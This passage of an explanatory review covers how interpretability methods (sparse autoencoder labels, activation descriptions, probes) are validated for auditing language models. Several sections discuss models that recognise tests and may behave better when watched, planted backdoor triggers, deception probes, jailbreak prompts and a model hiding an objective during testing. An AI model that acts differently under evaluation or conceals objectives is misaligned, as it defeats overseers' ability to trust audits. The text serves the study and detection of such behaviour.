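where hₜ(x) is the studied model's activation at token t. The cosine is 1 if the activation points exactly along v and 0 if it is at right angles to v. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the model, whereas nobody can check an NLA's claim about a model's reasoning so simply.

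De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained their generator on one layer of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They then gave a language model eight texts produced from a steering vector, which is a direction that pushes a model towards a concept or behaviour, and asked it which of ten concepts the vector stood for. The Jacobian lens in the table is another technique for reading concepts from a middle layer.

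| Source of the texts | 334 text concepts | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 96% | 84% |
| NLA | 93% | 86% |
| Jacobian lens | 85% | 71% |
| Search of ten million tokens | 61% | 51% |

The generator and the NLA were about equally good, and both clearly beat searching a corpus for the strongest examples. But the generated texts are also a kind of top example, so they don't show what activates a direction weakly. A language model wrote worse labels for SAE features from generated texts than from corpus texts, even though the generated texts activated 89% of the features.

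Cosine similarity has the same weakness as squared error. A text that reproduces everything in an activation except a component with 1% of the activation's squared length still scores 0.995. The generator also misses some triggers that matter to auditors. When it was given the direction that detects a planted trigger, 69% of its texts named the trigger if it was a theme, such as Norway or violins, but none did if it was a three-digit code. Corpus search succeeded on 5% of the codes.

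### Internal readings in Anthropic's later audits

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now focuses more on safety work that could have an effect within 18 months, including monitoring models' activations and investigating incidents in which models misbehaved. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

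NLAs suit investigations better than constant monitoring. They generate hundreds of tokens for every activation, so running one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. Probes and SAEs take much less compute, so a monitor could use them to choose which tokens an NLA should describe, but the NLA's descriptions would then leave out anything the probe or SAE missed.

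Anthropic has also made internal readings part of its audits before release. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that such readings suggested awareness of a possible test in about 29% of transcripts. In individual turns, the readings and the model's words often disagreed:

| Signs of test awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
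| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the internal readings only | 6.5% |
| In the model's words only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The readings revealed many more cases of awareness than the model's words did. But they clearly showed awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model expressed it, so the two methods work best together.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their system card also describes a test of whether the model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*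 (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

The card reveals little about how the awareness changed those choices, and cheema objects that readers therefore can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the audit. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. The steering that researchers used on Opus 4.6 could help measure this. They could suppress the direction associated with testing, rerun the same scenarios, and count how often the model chooses differently.

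## What a report on the whole distribution would contain

An auditor who receives only a feature's label and its top examples could ask for six more items. Each takes extra work and can still leave something out.

| Item | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label coverage in each band of activation | Checking about 50 firings per band | Cannot show what the feature misses |
| Hit rate on fresh texts | Writing or collecting texts that fit the label | Covers only the kinds of text that someone thought of |
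| Near-miss negatives (texts that almost fit the label) | Finding similar features and comparing texts | Tests only the confusions that someone chose |
| Results on several corpora | Running the model on each | Cannot reveal a trigger that none of them contains |
| Share of the activation left unexplained | Very little once the SAE has run | A small share can matter a great deal |
| An intervention at ordinary strength | More runs of the model and a way to score its output | Can work through a part the model doesn't normally use |

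Researchers have long known that a label should fit more than the top examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its labels on randomly chosen pieces of text to test how well they explained the entire range of activations. Other researchers have since sampled examples from different activation levels to write labels and to generate images.

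### A feature that fires on 10,000 tokens

Suppose a feature labelled "requests for secrecy" fires on 10,000 tokens of a corpus. An auditor sorts the firings into three bands by strength, draws 50 at random from each band and checks whether the label fits.

| Band | Firings | Average strength | Sampled firings that fit | Estimated total that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 8 | 47 of 50 (94%) | 188 |
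| Middling | 1,800 | 3 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 1,080 |
| Weak | 8,000 | 1 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 1,600 |

Label coverage is 94% in the top band but only 28.7% overall (2,868 of 10,000). Pooling the three samples would give 58%, which is much too high because the weak band is 40 times as large as the strong one. If W is a band's share of all firings, p the share of its sample that fits and n the size of the sample, then

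coverage = Σ W p

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √[Σ W² p(1 − p) / n]

The margin here is about 9 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the weak band. Drawing all 150 firings at random, without bands, would reduce it to about 7 points. But that sample would contain only about three strong firings, too few to say much about the top of the range.

The right average depends on the question. If the auditor wants an alarm whenever the feature fires, every firing should count equally, because a false alarm takes just as long to review whether the firing was strong or weak. In that case, 28.7% of the alarms would be correct. Restricting alarms to the strong band would raise this to 94% but would miss 93% of the firings that fit the label.

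If the question is how much of the feature's total activity the label describes, each firing should count in proportion to its strength:

(200 × 8 × 0.94 + 1,800 × 3 × 0.60 + 8,000 × 1 × 0.20) / (200 × 8 + 1,800 × 3 + 8,000 × 1) = 42.3%

This is a reasonable estimate of how much of the feature's effect the label covers if the effect grows in proportion to activation. Reconstruction error depends on squared strength, and squaring the band averages would raise the figure to about 63%. If the report gives the figures for each band, readers can calculate whichever average they need.

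A similar choice arises when researchers average label scores over a whole dictionary. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended in March 2025 that researchers also report an average weighted by how often each feature fires. They imagine an SAE in which most features each represent one specific pair of words, while a few features that nobody can interpret account for the rest. Most features would have excellent labels, but most of those active on an ordinary text would be unexplained. Weighting by frequency corrects for this. It is less useful to an auditor looking for a planted trigger, because a feature that almost never fires would hardly affect the average.

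Ten fitting examples out of ten are weaker evidence than they look. If the auditor draws ten strong firings at random and the label fits them all, the highest failure rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is the q for which

(1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.05

which is about 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 fitting examples in a row. Either result would apply only to the strong band, and the very top ten are not a random sample even of that.

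### Fresh texts, near misses and other languages

A language model can write fresh texts to test the hit rate, as in Tian and colleagues' experiment, but it may produce only typical cases, which can hide a feature's failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B labelled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, where guessing would score 0.5. The feature did not fire at all on the French phrase for "living room". An auditor who tested only English would have judged it almost perfect.

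Near-miss negatives test whether a label is too broad. In McCann's proposed comparison, they come from features that often fire on the same texts as the feature being tested. The overlap between two features is the number of texts on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. The test uses the eight features with the highest overlap and four pairs of texts for each.

McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. That looks too high, because 32 pairs contain only 64 texts, and Paulo and colleagues' detection test used 100. Even if a language model judged each text separately, it would answer 64 questions, compared with 20 when judging 100 texts five at a time. A greater weakness is that the near misses come only from concepts that have their own feature.

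Annotators have already recorded some of the missing information. In McCann's data, 70 features came with an annotator's note, and 39 of these notes contained a hedge such as "mostly" or "mainly". A pipeline that keeps only the short label loses those hedges.

### The unexplained share

A small unexplained share doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features the SAEs found were almost all among the most common, so an auditor looking for a rare one would probably have failed.

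A more useful measure would be how much information about a particular danger the SAE loses. Smith and colleagues measured this for harmful requests by training one probe on a model's original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. On familiar kinds of prompt, using the reconstructions lowered the AUC by less than 0.002. On prompts that included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safety training, it lowered the AUC by 0.048, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of the loss.

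### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotions, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false findings in neural networks. For example, a simple probe could use the activations of a BERT with random weights to partly predict whether film reviews were positive.

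The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, inferred from limited data and tested against alternatives. It distinguishes four ways such an estimate can fail, and the examples here apply them to labels.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The estimate varies with the sample | A label's score changes when researchers draw new examples |
| No permitted explanation fits well | A feature with no coherent pattern still gets a short label |
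| Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Pet" and "animal" both fit every firing |
| The measurement doesn't match the claim | Researchers test strong firings but describe all firings |

A larger sample reduces the first problem but may not reduce the third at all, since more pictures of pets would never distinguish "pet" from "animal". In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

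To test a finding against chance, researchers can repeat the analysis where the supposed mechanism is absent, for example after shuffling the labels or randomising the network's weights. If k of B such runs score at least as well as the real one, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Twenty runs are enough for p to fall to 1/21, or just under 0.05. Several of these controls need at most one pass through the model. But an auditor who screened 1,000 meaningless features this way would expect about 48 to reach that level by chance, and counting those as findings would repeat the mistake in the salmon study. The paper exempts exploratory work from these demands, so an auditor can still browse top examples for ideas to test.

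In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the random-weights control to SAEs, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions of the models, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They then trained SAEs on the trained and random versions and had a language model label 100 features from each SAE.

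In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in another control, which gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the trained versions had a clearer advantage.

The labels for the random networks' features may still be correct. One feature fires on the word "tasks" and another on "small". A random network gives the same word a consistent starting representation, so an SAE can find features for single words even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues distinguished trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Reporting this measure would help show whether a feature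 reflects more than the presence of a word.

Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs had label scores close to those of fully trained SAEs. They also scored about the same at detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69, against 0.72 for the trained SAEs) and at changing one fact while leaving others alone (0.73 against 0.72).

However, the version that came closest to full training was only partly random, because training could move each feature's direction as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. That limit still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a concept at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore align the features considerably with real concepts.

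The fact-editing score was 0.72 to 0.74 with full training and 0.57 to 0.62 when the researchers fixed the directions completely, so editing facts can distinguish learned directions from random ones. Detecting a concept with one feature did not distinguish them, since both kinds of SAE scored 0.70 at one setting. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

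### One feature or the whole activation

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a probe on the whole activation instead of choosing a feature. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data. This was an SAE method for only 14 tasks, and adding SAE methods to the options slightly lowered the average test result.

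How well SAE probes compare depends on how good the ordinary probes are. SAE probes that read only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text and the ordinary probes still read only the last token, then fell to 8.7% when both could use the whole text.

The labels were sometimes misleading as well. The best single feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

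A single feature did perform best in one case. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences that seemed to be mislabeled, a feature for ungrammatical text did better than a probe using 128 features, which did better than one using the whole activation. The probes had probably learned some of the dataset's mistakes.

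Smith and colleagues found that a probe that detected harmful requests from the whole activation had an AUC of about 0.999 even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on new data, so the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Neel Nanda, who worked on the study, replied that such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Marks is right that the experiment can't settle what SAEs have learned, but an auditor who needs to detect harmful requests should still prefer the probe.

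Probes are seriously limited by their need for labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown trait does not have. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues learned from an SAE feature for question marks that only their harmless prompts contained questions. Their probe might otherwise have learned to detect punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe, so SAEs are not the only way to find them.

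Later work also makes probes look less dependable than the 0.999 suggests. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that deception probes can fire on honest answers. A single general probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper bound, though their tests on synthetic data suggest it can be reached when the type of deception is known in advance.

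Base rates matter for probes too. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that catch 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, only about one in 100 flagged responses would be deceptive.

### What better sampling cannot fix

A label can be accurate at every level of activation and still describe something the model doesn't use. Suppose a corpus contains invoices and recipes, each in English or French, and the model's later layers use language and document type separately. An SAE could learn "French" and "invoice" as separate features, but both would be active on every French invoice. Because training favors fewer active features, the SAE may instead learn one feature for each of the four combinations. The "French invoice" feature could then have perfect label coverage and a perfect hit rate, even though no later layer uses that combination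 as a unit.

Activations also contain patterns from the data that the model may not use. If the fraudulent emails in a corpus tend to have long signatures, the activations may reflect signature length whether or not the model uses it to recognise fraud. Even the activations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can contain such patterns.

More samples from the same activations can't resolve this, because they show when a feature fires but not what later layers do with it. Interventions can help, and so can methods that take the model's computation into account, such as transcoders. But transcoders are also trained to use few features at once, so they might still merge the language and the type of document into one feature.

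Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to any attempt to explain a model through its small parts. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They prefer to study patterns across many neurons and to test and adjust the model at that level.

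Their point about unusual cases applies to the "requests for secrecy" feature. The report by bands shows that about 7,100 firings don't fit the label but doesn't explain any of them. The objection is weaker against a narrower audit, since an auditor may need to answer one question about a model without explaining all of it. Their claim that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" is also out of date, since descriptions of activations helped Anthropic find faulty training data in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

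In AuditBench, prompting found more of the planted behaviours than reading activations did, which gives some support for judging a model only by what it does. But Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. Further behavioural tests would help only if at least one of them led the model to reveal the objective. Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to have evidence from probes, activation patching and comparisons of the model before and after training, although they accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to make up by itself for what behavioural tests miss.
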